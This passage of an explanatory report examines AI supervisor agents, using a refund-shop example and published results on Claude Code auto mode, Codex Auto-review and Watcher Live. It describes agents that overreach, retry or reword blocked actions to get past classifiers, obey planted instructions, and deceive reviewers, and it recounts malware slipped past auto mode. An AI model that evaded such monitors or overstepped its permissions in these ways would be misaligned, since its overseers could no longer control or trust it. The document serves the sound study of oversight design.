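In April 2026 the two regulators and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this guidance. The new version, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge and describes the people who perform it as having expertise, independence, and the standing and influence "to effect any change". But it isn't enforceable, and bank supervisors won't criticize a bank solely for departing from it. It also excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, so each bank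 has to decide how to control its agents through its own risk management. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use AI, including agents. The guidance therefore doesn't require anyone to apply effective challenge to supervisor agents, though it is a sound idea to borrow for them.

### What logs and advice can do

The formula for harm prevented counts only the harm from refunds the supervisor is currently overseeing, but much of a log's value comes later. Suppose the finance manager reads a month of records and notices that 12 of the 20 improper refunds a day happen because the worker takes the delivery date from the customer's message. The shop then has the worker look up the date in the carrier's record instead. If that works, it saves $1,800 a day without delaying any refunds, and leaves $1,200 a day of improper refunds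 for a gate to catch.

Logs also show patterns that can't be seen in any single action. DeBardeleben recommends auditing over long periods because an agent's reach can grow gradually through steps that each look reasonable. If the worker's average refund rose from $60 to $190 over three months, with every payment under the $200 limit, only somebody who compared the months would see a problem.

A company also needs records to decide how much freedom to give a worker. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) argues that this decision should depend on the worker's results before anyone corrects them. In the shop, the worker gets 98% of requests right. After the supervisor stops 16 improper refunds, 99.6% of requests end without an improper payment. If the shop looks only at the second figure, it may conclude that the worker no longer needs a supervisor, even though the figure is that high because of the supervisor.

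These arguments strongly support keeping logs, but they give little reason to do without a gate. A gate records everything it decides, so a shop that has one keeps all these benefits. Somebody also needs the authority to change the worker in response to what the log shows, and the shop keeps losing money until they make that change.

The argument from influence is harder to answer. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority to AI systems that advise managers. A system that picks the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority while the managers keep the formal sign-off. By the same reasoning, a supervisor without a veto could have a lot of control, and so be more than a recorder, if others usually follow its advice. If it can only comment, but does so before the payment and the worker heeds 70% of its warnings,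 the shop saves 0.8 × 0.7 × $3,000 = $1,680 a day, seven times what the next-morning log saves.

But the 70% is an average, and the worker is least likely to act on a comment when it matters most. A worker that has misread a date has no reason to resist a correction, but one chasing a target may ignore it, just as many of Li and colleagues' agents ignored their rules. Influence also guarantees the shop no minimum rate of compliance. A new version of the worker might act on only 30% of the warnings, and nothing in the payment system would compensate for the ones it ignored.

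A supervisor's influence can also undo the authority of the person above it. If the finance manager sees only the supervisor's summary of each held refund, she will mostly decide as the summary suggests. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) sets a sensible test for whether a person's approval is meaningful. The person must be able to inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and actually overrule the recommendation. Otherwise the approval risks becoming a formality, and the person may be blamed for results they couldn't control.

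### What does authority cost?

The most obvious drawback of a gate is false blocks. When a logger wrongly flags a customer, the person reading the log loses some time, but a gate that makes the same mistake withholds the customer's money. The gate in the shop saves $2,160 a day more than the next-morning log, and false blocks reduce that advantage. If each one costs the shop $10 in staff time and goodwill, the gate still saves more than the log until it blocks 22% of proper requests. If each costs $50, because some customers never come back, that threshold falls to about 4%. Halder's design would probably produce a fair number of false blocks, since it splits the check among many narrow specialists and acts if any one of them flags a problem.

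A gate also makes the shop dependent on the supervisor, whereas a logger that goes down only leaves a gap in the records. If the company that hosts the supervisor's model has an outage, the shop can either let all refunds through or stop them all. If it lets them through, anyone planning a fraud has a reason to wait for an outage or cause one. If it stops them, no customer can get a refund until the supervisor is working again.

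Authority can also reduce what the supervisor finds out. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate helps his boss become informed only if he gains more from an informed boss than from keeping control himself. When their interests differ enough, he keeps quiet. The same thing can happen even if an AI worker doesn't reason this way. If developers try several versions of the worker and keep the one that closes the most requests, they will drop versions that mention awkward details, because those trigger more holds. A supervisor that can place holds therefore needs the order and delivery records even more than a logger does.

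Finally, a supervisor that can release money gives others a reason to deceive it. In the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, forged board papers got everything made free because the AI chief executive had the power to approve it. DeBardeleben warns that a capable agent may also learn to manipulate the process that reviews it. A false approval may be worse than none, since a person who sees "approved by supervisor" on a refund has less reason to check it.

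The shop can limit this risk by giving the supervisor only powers that restrict the worker. The supervisor can hold or block a refund or withdraw the worker's access, but it can't raise the $200 limit or pay anybody itself. Somebody who deceives it into approving a refund gets no more than they could have got from the worker alone. They might still deceive it into blocking refunds the shop owes or shutting the worker down, but the finance manager could usually fix that within the day.

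### Which actions need which powers?

DeBardeleben's rule is to base controls on what a system can change and how hard the change is to undo, not simply on how capable the model is. He thinks a weaker model that has to submit its changes for review may be safer in practice than a stronger one with direct access and sparse logs. Controls should also account for how fast the harm builds up and how long the action can wait.

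| Kind of action | Example | Powers it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo, harm builds slowly | Putting a request in the wrong queue | See and comment, with a person reading a sample |
| Easy to undo, harm builds fast | Showing a wrong price on the website | See at once, undo automatically, withdraw access if it happens again |
| Hard to undo, can wait | Paying a refund | Return, hold or block before the payment |
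| Hard to undo, can't wait | Putting a free replacement on a van that leaves in five minutes | Block above a fixed limit, let through below it |

A hold is useless with the van, which will have left by the time the finance manager answers. The shop has to decide beforehand what the worker can send. It might allow replacements worth up to $50 without asking and block anything more expensive. The shop will lose some items worth up to $50 and disappoint some customers who were owed more, but it knows the most it can lose on each parcel.

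Automatic undo works for the website price because the supervisor only has to restore a number the shop has already approved. It doesn't fix sales made at the wrong price before the correction, so a price change that could cost thousands of dollars in a minute should go through a gate, as refunds do.

A supervisor withdraws credentials or stops a worker mostly in response to a pattern of actions. Suppose the supervisor blocks a refund, and the worker tries again with a different order number, then splits the amount in two, then offers store credit. The supervisor is right to block each attempt, but the worker can keep trying, and one attempt may look proper. Halder wants a supervisor to remember that a worker has tried the same trick three times in a month. After the third attempt, the shop's supervisor should cancel the worker's access to payments and hand the pending requests to the finance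 manager.

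## How well do AI supervisors approve and block actions?

The best-documented supervisor that can block actions is auto mode, a setting in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. It used to ask the programmer before most of these actions, but in auto mode a second model, called the classifier, decides whether to allow them. Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 and began making it the default in August.

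Auto mode's classifier only approves or blocks each action that reaches it, and does no coordination.

### How auto mode decides

According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code checks each action in a fixed order. It first applies the user's rules, which can allow the action, deny it or require the user's approval. It then lets the worker read files and edit those in the project without review, apart from some protected files such as Claude Code's own settings. A programmer can usually spot and reverse a bad edit through version control, which records changes to a project. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, changes outside the project and the launch of other agents.

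Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March, explains that the classifier sees only the user's messages and the worker's tool calls. The software removes the worker's commentary and the tool results, so the worker can't use its commentary to persuade the classifier to approve an action, and an instruction planted in a web page can't reach the classifier directly. A separate probe scans tool results for such instructions and warns the worker. But if the worker deletes "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the worker looked up the job or made up the name. Anthropic has since given the classifier a little more information, such as the project's instruction file and, before a command that would discard work, whether any work is unsaved.

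The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it flags the action, the second stage reviews the same material, this time reasoning through the case before making the final decision.

In March, there were more than 20 default block rules. They covered destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting code or services from outside, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. The list has grown since, but some rules have loosened. For example, the March rules blocked pushing changes directly to a project's main branch by default, which the current rules normally allow.

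A user can lift many of the blocks, but only by naming the action and what makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" isn't enough to let the worker overwrite a project's shared history, because the user hasn't named the branch.

When the classifier blocks an action, the worker gets a reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person. If nobody was there to ask, the March version ended the run. The current version still blocks the action but lets the worker continue.

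### The March 2026 tests

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | False blocks, real actions | Misses, real overreaching actions | Misses, synthetic leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false blocks, but it also clears some harmful actions that the first stage had caught. That may suit programmers, who would soon switch off a tool that blocked one action in twelve, but a payment system could reasonably use the first stage alone. If these rates held for refunds, which nobody has tested, the full classifier would let through three or four of the shop's 20 improper payments a day and stop about four proper ones. The first stage alone would let through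 one or two improper payments and stop 83 proper ones. It would save the shop about $310 more a day, but the finance manager would have to spend four more hours a day checking payments, which is more time than she has.

The 17% is also a rough figure, because it comes from nine misses in 52. True miss rates from 9.4% to 29.7% are compatible with that result at the usual 95% confidence level (by the Wilson method), so between two and six of the shop's 20 improper payments might get through.

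The choice of cases also makes the results somewhat less certain. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out overreaching that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used this set to tune the first stage, which probably makes the results look slightly better than they would on new cases.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had asked the worker to "clean up the PR", a set of proposed code changes, and the classifier took this as permission for a force-push. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent test of auto mode and focuses on this kind of ambiguity. The test's 128 prompts make the user's goal clear but leave open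 which resources the worker may touch, how far the effects may reach or how much risk is acceptable. The miss rate on such requests may differ from the rate measured on ordinary work.

A blocked worker can also try again, up to a limit of three blocks. If each attempt at the same harmful result had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three attempts would succeed 43% of the time (1 − 0.83³). The real chance is probably lower because repeated attempts resemble one another. But in a run with nobody present, the limit no longer stops the worker from making more than three attempts.

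False blocks add up in the same way. With a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 checked actions has a 10% chance of at least one false block even if the worker does nothing wrong. At Gusto, a software company, about 10% of sessions include a block. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about customers, treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. It may be, but false blocks alone could produce a similar figure, so Gusto would have to check whether the blocks were right.

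### Do people do better?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares auto mode with human approvers. A research firm hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They knew it was an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%).

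The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed. It follows that both blocked 137 and neither blocked 110. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier caught, but only 5% of the 116 that it missed. A person approving commands at this pace is therefore a poor backup for the classifier, because they tend to approve the commands it misses.

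The study is strong evidence that people who click through prompts miss many harmful commands, but weaker evidence about careful reviewers. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where none of their own code was at risk. Their block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's stayed flat. The company that sells the classifier ran the comparison. It doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked in the study, which matters because a supervisor that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

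In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of these prompts are for harmless commands, so the figure doesn't measure how often people miss harmful ones. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests they push back more when judging a piece of work than a single command. A quarter of interactive sessions start with nearly all the checks switched off, and for those users the alternative to auto mode is close to no supervision. Anthropic conceded in March that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

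Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" means damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live company database. A model did the grading, but the bigger problem is that users chose the mode themselves. Vorwerck describes a cloud engineer at Gusto who switches from auto mode to manual approval when he works on live infrastructure. If many users do the same, serious harm will be more common in manual sessions because the work is riskier, even if manual approval catches as much as auto mode does.

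### Codex and Watcher

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar supervisor called Auto-review, but most of the worker's actions never reach it. Codex runs in a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can change files only in approved folders and normally can't use the network. Inside the sandbox, it works without approval. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, when the worker asks to do something the sandbox or another approval rule doesn't permit, a separate reviewer agent decides whether to allow it. The worker's turn ends after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

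*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot of the reviewer's use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied seven. The worker found a safer route in four of those cases and asked the user in three. The reviewer rarely blocked the worker, but these counts can't establish whether the seven denials and 713 approvals were correct. On synthetic cases, the reviewer caught 90.3% of overreaching actions. It caught 99.3% of attacks that used planted instructions to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data, and 90.2% once the test also included destructive deletions and tampering. The researchers considered most of the additional misses too minor to worry about.

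Watcher Live, from the AI safety company Apollo Research, can oversee Claude Code, Codex or another agent. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* describes three steps. Fixed rules settle 55% of actions. A cheap model screens the rest and passes about 6% of all actions to a stronger model, which scores them for severity from 1 to 10. By default, Watcher acts on scores of 6 or more, but users can change the threshold.

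| Supervisor | Misses | Tested on | Blocks in ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, March 2026 | 17% | 52 real overreaching actions | 0.4% of actions, counting only false blocks |
| Codex Auto-review | 9.7% | Synthetic overreaching actions | 0.07% of actions |
| Watcher Live | 7.1% | Synthetic actions of severity 8 to 10 | Under 0.1% of actions |

The companies reported all of these figures themselves, and each used its own cases, so the figures can't be used to rank the products. Auto mode has the worst miss rate in the table, but its rate is the only one measured on real incidents, which seem to be harder. On synthetic leaks, its miss rate was 5.7%. Watcher's result leaves out actions of severity 4 to 7, including those just above and below the blocking threshold, where a supervisor is most likely to make mistakes. Watcher caught every case rated 9 or 10 and blocked none rated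 1 to 3. Apollo made the cases by inserting failures into real sessions, and models assigned the scores after Apollo had compared their judgement with more than 100 human labels.

The companies disagree about what a supervisor should read. Anthropic found that its classifier did worse when it saw the worker's messages and tool results, possibly because the worker's framing influenced the decision. Apollo found that removing the worker's messages made its monitor worse, while removing tool results did little harm and saved a lot of money. OpenAI's reviewer gets both, but not the worker's hidden reasoning. The results may differ because Anthropic was looking at workers that had reasoned their way into overstepping, and such a worker's explanation is likely to mislead. In other failures, the worker's messages may reveal the problem. A shop that builds its own supervisor would have to test it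 on its own refunds, both with and without this material.

One test put two of the products side by side. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack them with instructions planted in the material the agents read, using 72 scenarios ten times each. None of the attacks succeeded against the three Claude models in auto mode, and 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under Auto-review. But even without auto mode, only 0.09% succeeded against the Claude models, so nearly all the resistance came from the worker and the test says little about the supervisor. It says more about Auto-review, since 19.03% of the attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded when it ran without review. (OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.)

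Apollo also tested auto mode with synthetic attacks designed to get past it. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The second round included some attacks that Anthropic had never seen, so Anthropic hadn't simply patched the examples it was given.

### When the command hides its effect

A supervisor that reads only the proposed command can miss harm that the command's text doesn't reveal. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a worker that runs a project's standard clean-up command. The same command deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, because each project defines "clean" in its own file.

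Wu and colleagues tested systems on 102 tasks in which a tool with a harmless name secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file, and on 102 matching tasks in which the tool was safe. With six existing systems, including auto mode, harm occurred in 35.3% to 94.1% of the dangerous tasks. Their system, Caper, first runs each command in a sealed container, reports the changes to a separate approver, and then keeps the result or restores the earlier state. With Caper, harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, and one of the 102 safe tasks was wrongly blocked. The gap was smaller on a broader set of 682 tasks, where harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks with Caper and 14.8% to 21.2% with the other systems.

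Wu and colleagues designed both Caper and the test with hidden tools. They also ran auto mode with an OpenAI model as the classifier, so their results don't give a miss rate for the version Anthropic ships. The results show that better information can reduce misses and false blocks together, whereas the two stages of auto mode trade one for the other.

Trial runs have to leave out steps that can't be undone. Caper cuts off the network during the trial because it can't recall data that has left the container. Similarly, the shop could test a refund against a copy of its records and see that it would be the second one on the order, but it can't send $150 to a customer's bank as a test.

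### Fixed rules or a model's judgement?

Some programmers doubt that a second model should approve or block actions at all. When Claude Code's auto mode came out, Simon Willison, a software developer who follows coding agents closely, objected that AI-based protection is non-deterministic, so the same check can give different results when repeated. He wanted a sandbox that limits file access and network connections by fixed rules. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, also recommended continuing to use isolated environments.

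The August figures partly changed Willison's mind about auto mode. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that it is better than asking people to approve actions all day, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He also asks for independent confirmation of the results on planted instructions. He describes a software package whose documentation tells the agent to fetch a second, malicious package before running the tests, and doesn't see how any version of auto mode could prevent that.

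Later that month, a security researcher got past auto mode with malicious code hidden in an archive. Willison (2026) reports that in a few runs, Claude noticed the malware and tried to shut it down, but auto mode's classifier, which had approved the action that started the malware, blocked the clean-up. A false block usually means the agent has to try again, but here it prolonged an attack. Willison agreed with the researcher that agents at risk of attack are safe only in a sandbox.

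A fixed rule gives the same answer however persuasive the worker or an attacker is, and anyone can check in advance what it will do. Makers of AI supervisors reply that fixed rules can't take intent into account. Apollo Research notes that installing a package can be what the task needs or the start of an attack, and only the context shows which. In one of Anthropic's cases, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the worker tried to use a role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked it because the role didn't match the request. A fixed rule can forbid that role to everyone, but it can't make exceptions based on whether someone needs it.

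*When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) found that Claude Code's built-in permission controls could enforce at most about 17% of the security rules that programmers write for it in plain English. The controls match fixed patterns, so they can block a named command, file or website. They can't enforce a rule like "never commit secrets" because they don't inspect what is in a file.

Fixed rules also depend on the people who write them, who often make them too broad. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered a whole programming language, which in practice allows nearly anything. Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit inside OpenAI. Auto mode suspends these broad rules while it is running.

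Distinguishing rules that match the text of a command from limits on what a command can reach resolves much of the dispute. A worker can often get past a text rule by rewriting the command so that the rule no longer matches it. A sandbox with no network connection is much harder to get around, because there is no connection to send data over, however the command is written. But a sandbox doesn't protect what is inside it, so a worker with permission to edit a project can still ruin it.

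For the refund shop, the division looks like this:

| Question | Fixed rule | Supervisor model |
|---|---|---|
| Is the refund under $200? | Decides it every time | Usually gets it right, for no benefit |
| Has this order already had a refund? | Decides it if the payment record is complete | Can look for signs of one that the record lacks |
| Can the worker send money some other way? | Prevents it by withholding access | Can stop only the actions that reach it |
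| Is the customer asking for a refund or a replacement? | Can't tell | Can judge from the message |
| Did "sort this out for her" authorise a late refund? | Can't tell | Can judge, but auto mode's misses were mostly of this kind |
| Can clever wording change the verdict? | No | Yes |

The companies that use these supervisors mostly combine them with fixed controls. In OpenAI's own setup, described in *Running Codex safely*, the sandbox sets the boundary and Auto-review judges requests to cross it. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers forbid the most dangerous commands outright, such as deleting a folder and everything in it, and let the classifier judge the rest. In the shop, the payment system should likewise refuse a $250 refund even if the supervisor has approved it.

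If a programmer tells Claude Code not to push any changes until she has reviewed them, the classifier treats that as a reason to block a push. But her instruction isn't a fixed rule. The classifier rereads the conversation at each check, and in a long session the software may shorten the conversation and drop her message. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a deny rule instead.

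## When should a supervisor escalate, and to whom?

The coffee machine refund breaks the shop's 30-day limit, and only the finance manager can make an exception. So the supervisor escalates, meaning it passes the decision to someone with more authority or knowledge.

A supervisor may need to escalate because it lacks authority or because it is in doubt. If the finance manager has authorised it to approve refunds only up to $200, it has to escalate a $400 refund even if the shop plainly owes the money. It should also escalate a $150 refund with conflicting delivery dates, because it might decide wrongly. The chance of error matters only in the second case, because being confident doesn't authorise the supervisor to approve a $400 refund.

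### What does a complete escalation rule contain?

"Escalate doubtful refunds" is not yet a usable rule. The shop has to settle six things in advance:

| Part | In the refund shop | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A refund above $200, or one with more than a 4% chance of being improper | Some bad refunds go out while harmless ones wait |
| Named owner | The finance manager, or her deputy after the time limit | Everyone who sees the alert assumes that a colleague is dealing with it |
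| Information | The order, the proposed payment, the policy, the records that conflict and what the worker has done so far | She has to look everything up again or trust a one-line summary |
| Time limit | Four working hours, then four more for the deputy | Nobody can tell a slow answer from no answer |
| Default if nobody answers | The shop refuses the refund and tells the customer how to contest this | The request stalls, or the software releases the money |
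| Power to act | She can release or refuse the payment, or suspend the worker | She finds the fault and then has to persuade someone else to act on it |

Each escalated case needs one named person responsible for it at any given moment. If an alert goes to an inbox shared by five people and nobody answers, none of them has failed to do their job. Two of them might also answer, and one may release a refund while the other refuses it.

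AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, a page of advice for companies that build agents, warns that without clear criteria, some high-risk actions go ahead while low-risk ones wait for review. It also warns that without a time limit or a fallback, agents can stall indefinitely when the reviewer is away. AWS recommends sending the reviewer a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and the history of the run. If the reviewer doesn't answer in time, the system should send the request to a second reviewer or apply a safe default.

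Escalation doesn't work if the owner lacks the context, time or expertise to decide, as *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) points out. The owner's incentives matter too. A head of customer service whose bonus depends on happy customers has a reason to release every refund, while the finance manager, who answers for refund losses, has a reason to refuse them. The shop should therefore also count the refunds the finance manager wrongly refuses.

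### When is asking worth the cost?

For doubtful cases, the trigger can come from a comparison of costs. The supervisor should escalate when

chance of a wrong decision × cost of a wrong decision > cost of asking

Suppose the finance manager needs six minutes for an escalated case, twice as long as a routine check, because the records conflict and she has to write down her reasons. If an hour of her time costs the shop $60, each escalation costs $6. An improper refund costs $150, so the supervisor should escalate when the chance of a mistake is above 6 ÷ 150 = 4%. At a 3% chance, the expected loss from paying the refund is $4.50, which is less than the cost of escalating. At 10%, the expected loss is $15, so the supervisor should escalate.

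For the same reason, the shop shouldn't send her every request. Only 2% are improper, so the expected loss on an unreviewed request is $3. Asking her about all 1,000 would cost $6,000 a day and save at most $3,000.

A supervisor that can block payments may also refuse a customer who is owed money. If that mistake costs the shop $50 in staff time and lost business, blocking a refund that has a 95% chance of being improper has an expected cost of 0.05 × $50 = $2.50, which is less than the cost of asking. Blocking becomes cheaper than asking when the chance reaches 88%, so the supervisor should pay below 4%, ask between 4% and 88%, and block above that. If a false block costs only $10, the upper limit drops to 40%.

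These thresholds assume that the finance manager always decides correctly. If she catches only a share d of the improper refunds that reach her, but never refuses a proper one, the lower threshold becomes 6 ÷ (150 × d). It is 5% if d is 80%, and 29% if d is 13.6%, the share of dangerous commands that paid testers blocked in Anthropic's study.

The supervisor's estimate of the chance that a refund is improper also has to be about right, and a language model can state a bad estimate confidently. The shop can check the estimates against results. Of the refunds that the supervisor rated at about 10%, roughly one in ten should turn out to be improper.

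Waiting may add to the cost of asking. Mirsky and colleagues describe older research on when a machine should hand control to a person, which weighs the quality of the decision against delay and the burden of coordination. If each hour of waiting costs the shop $1 in goodwill and an answer takes four hours, the wait adds $4, which brings the cost of asking to $10 and raises the threshold to 6.7%.

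### How much can one person oversee?

The shop's supervisor flags 16 of the 20 improper refunds. Suppose it also flags 3% of the 980 legitimate requests, or about 29. The finance manager then gets about 45 cases a day, which take her 4.5 hours to review. Her time costs about $270 and saves the shop $2,400, so escalating these cases is well worth it.

But she has only three hours a day for refunds, enough for 30 cases, so the other 15 wait. After ten working days the backlog is 150 cases, or five days' work for her, and she can't meet a four-hour time limit. If the shop can't give her another hour and a half a day, it should have her take the cases with the highest expected losses first and raise the threshold for escalating until the queue stops growing. When her time runs short, a question costs more than $6, because it displaces another case. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing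 Abstraction for Computer Science*, considers this problem central to oversight, which he thinks is shifting from giving commands to allocating attention.

The shop can use the same numbers to choose a default for flagged refunds that nobody answers. Each day, paying them all would lose the shop up to $2,400, while refusing them all would wrong about 29 customers. Refusing is cheaper unless each wrongly refused customer costs the shop more than about $82.

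Making the supervisor stricter can easily cost more than it saves. Suppose a stricter setting flags 18 of the 20 improper refunds but also 9% of the sound requests. The finance manager gets about 61 more cases a day, which costs $365 and saves the shop another $300. The shop is deciding whether to add these extra flags, and only two of the 61 (3.3%) are right, even though 17% of all flags are still right, far above the threshold.

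At ten times the volume, one owner can't handle every case properly. With 10,000 requests a day and the original error rates, about 454 cases would reach her daily, or 45 hours of work. If she did nothing else for eight hours, she could decide 80 of them properly or spend 63 seconds on each of the 454. If she rushed through them all, she would still sign every decision, so the log would look complete.

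In management, the span of control is the number of people one manager can supervise effectively. For AI workers, it makes more sense to count the requests behind the cases that reach the manager:

requests one owner can oversee = hours available ÷ (share escalated × hours per case)

When 4.5% of requests are escalated and each escalation takes six minutes, the finance manager can cover about 660 requests in her three hours a day, or about 1,760 in eight hours. So she can't quite oversee one refund worker in the time she has, and she couldn't oversee two even if she did nothing else. If the shop could cut its false flags from 3% to 0.4%, the false-block rate Anthropic measured on its employees' coding actions, only about 2% of requests would reach her, and she could cover about 4,000 in eight hours.

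Adding supervisor agents doesn't widen the span of oversight if they all send their cases to the same person. At 10,000 requests a day, the shop needs either six full-time owners and a rule for dividing cases among them, or a supervisor that makes fewer mistakes.

### Do human overseers stay good at it?

The arithmetic assumes that the finance manager's 45th decision of the day is as good as her first. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) doubt this. They write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", and they expect her decisions to get worse over the longer run as well as within a day.

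In the short run, people who approve one request after another develop approval fatigue and stop paying close attention. Over months, they may also lose the skills that checking requires. Mitchell and colleagues take this argument from Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 described an "irony of automation": as a machine does more, its operator gets less practice and is less prepared when the machine fails. If the worker handles every ordinary refund, the finance manager may gradually lose her sense of what one looks like.

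Training can make this worse. If developers reward an agent whenever a person approves its work, a tired reviewer who approves anything that reads well teaches it to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. The next review is then likely to be even less careful. In the shop, developers might notice that the finance manager always releases a certain kind of refund and tell the supervisor to stop asking about it. If she released those refunds because she was tired, the supervisor would no longer ask her about the cases she gets wrong.

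This position paper has no experiment of its own and draws on decades of research on automation, newer studies of people who use chatbots, and programmers' own accounts. The evidence for fatigue is strong, but there is much less evidence that months of supervising agents erode a person's skill. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to judge, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions while a plan with many steps is still running. Their reply is persuasive for long coding projects, but less so for refunds, which are short, separate cases with records she can look up.

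Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, looked at what overseers actually do. In July and August 2025, they interviewed 17 experienced software developers for about an hour each. All of them used coding agents at work at least weekly, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The interviewer asked what they did before, during and after an agent's run, and the researchers grouped the answers into four forms of oversight work:

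- *A priori control*: setting limits and standing instructions before giving the agent a task, such as a list of things it may never delete.
- *Co-planning*: drafting the plan with the agent and splitting the task into pieces small enough to check.
- *Real-time monitoring*: watching the agent's logs as it works, and stopping it if it goes off track.
- *Post hoc review*: reading, testing and correcting the finished work.

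While the agent worked, the developers rarely monitored it, and most never read its reasoning. In the final review, they treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was right, and skimmed summaries for anything odd. When they didn't know the subject, they tended to trust the agent. One developer reviewed every line of a feature written in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, found that the code "looked legit", and shipped it.

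An escalation in the middle of a run will often reach somebody who hasn't been following it, so the supervisor has to send the run's history with its question. Sending work back also takes more of a person's time than answering one question. Developers felt they had to review all the code again after each correction, because the agent might have changed something else. If the finance manager returns a refund to the worker and then has to review it again, the shop may pay for her six minutes of review twice.

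Seventeen interviews can't show how common any of this is, and the developers mostly gave their agents small tasks, which need less watching. The study also isn't independent support for the paper by Mitchell and colleagues, which cites it several times and shares an author with it, Samir Passi.

People can check less for reasons other than fatigue. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI, which is roughly the threshold rule applied by feel. But some realised only afterwards that they had been checking less. How much participants interacted wasn't a reliable sign of good oversight, so the shop can't judge the finance manager's attention by counting the cases she opens.

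A better test, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend, is to plant known errors. Suppose the shop adds two improper test refunds a day to the finance manager's queue, set up so that no money is paid if she approves them. Reviewing them takes her 12 minutes a day. After 20 working days she has seen 40, and if she has approved 10 of them, she catches about 75% of improper refunds. The shop should then raise the threshold from 4% to 5.3% or find out what is tiring her. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to do well on the test without checking any better.

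They also suggest enforced breaks, rotating people between tasks, reviewing related actions together, and regular practice at doing the work without AI. None of these depends on a tired person noticing that she is tired. Another suggestion is to have reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation. The shop could do this and still follow AWS's advice to send the agent's reasoning along with the request. The finance manager would see the records and enter a provisional answer before the software showed her the supervisor's reasoning.

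### The act-or-ask game

The supervisor and the finance manager may also adapt to each other. The supervisor gains little by asking a manager who rarely checks, and she gains little by checking if it rarely asks about anything serious. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) analyses this kind of problem mathematically.

In Overman and Bayati's game, an agent has an action ready at each step and chooses whether to carry it out or ask first. At the same time, a person chooses whether to trust the agent or check. The person can change the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the person checks. Overman and Bayati give the person no way to stop an agent that acts without asking, because they want to know what would make an agent ask voluntarily.

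In the version they test, the agent and the person receive the same reward. It falls by a large amount if an unsafe action goes ahead and by a small amount each time the agent asks or the person checks. Take a flagged refund with a 40% chance of being improper, so that paying it has an expected cost of $60, and split the $6 cost of asking into $1 for the interruption and $5 for the check. The expected costs are then:

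| | Finance manager trusts | Finance manager checks |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor acts | $60 | $65 |
| Supervisor asks | $61 | $6 |

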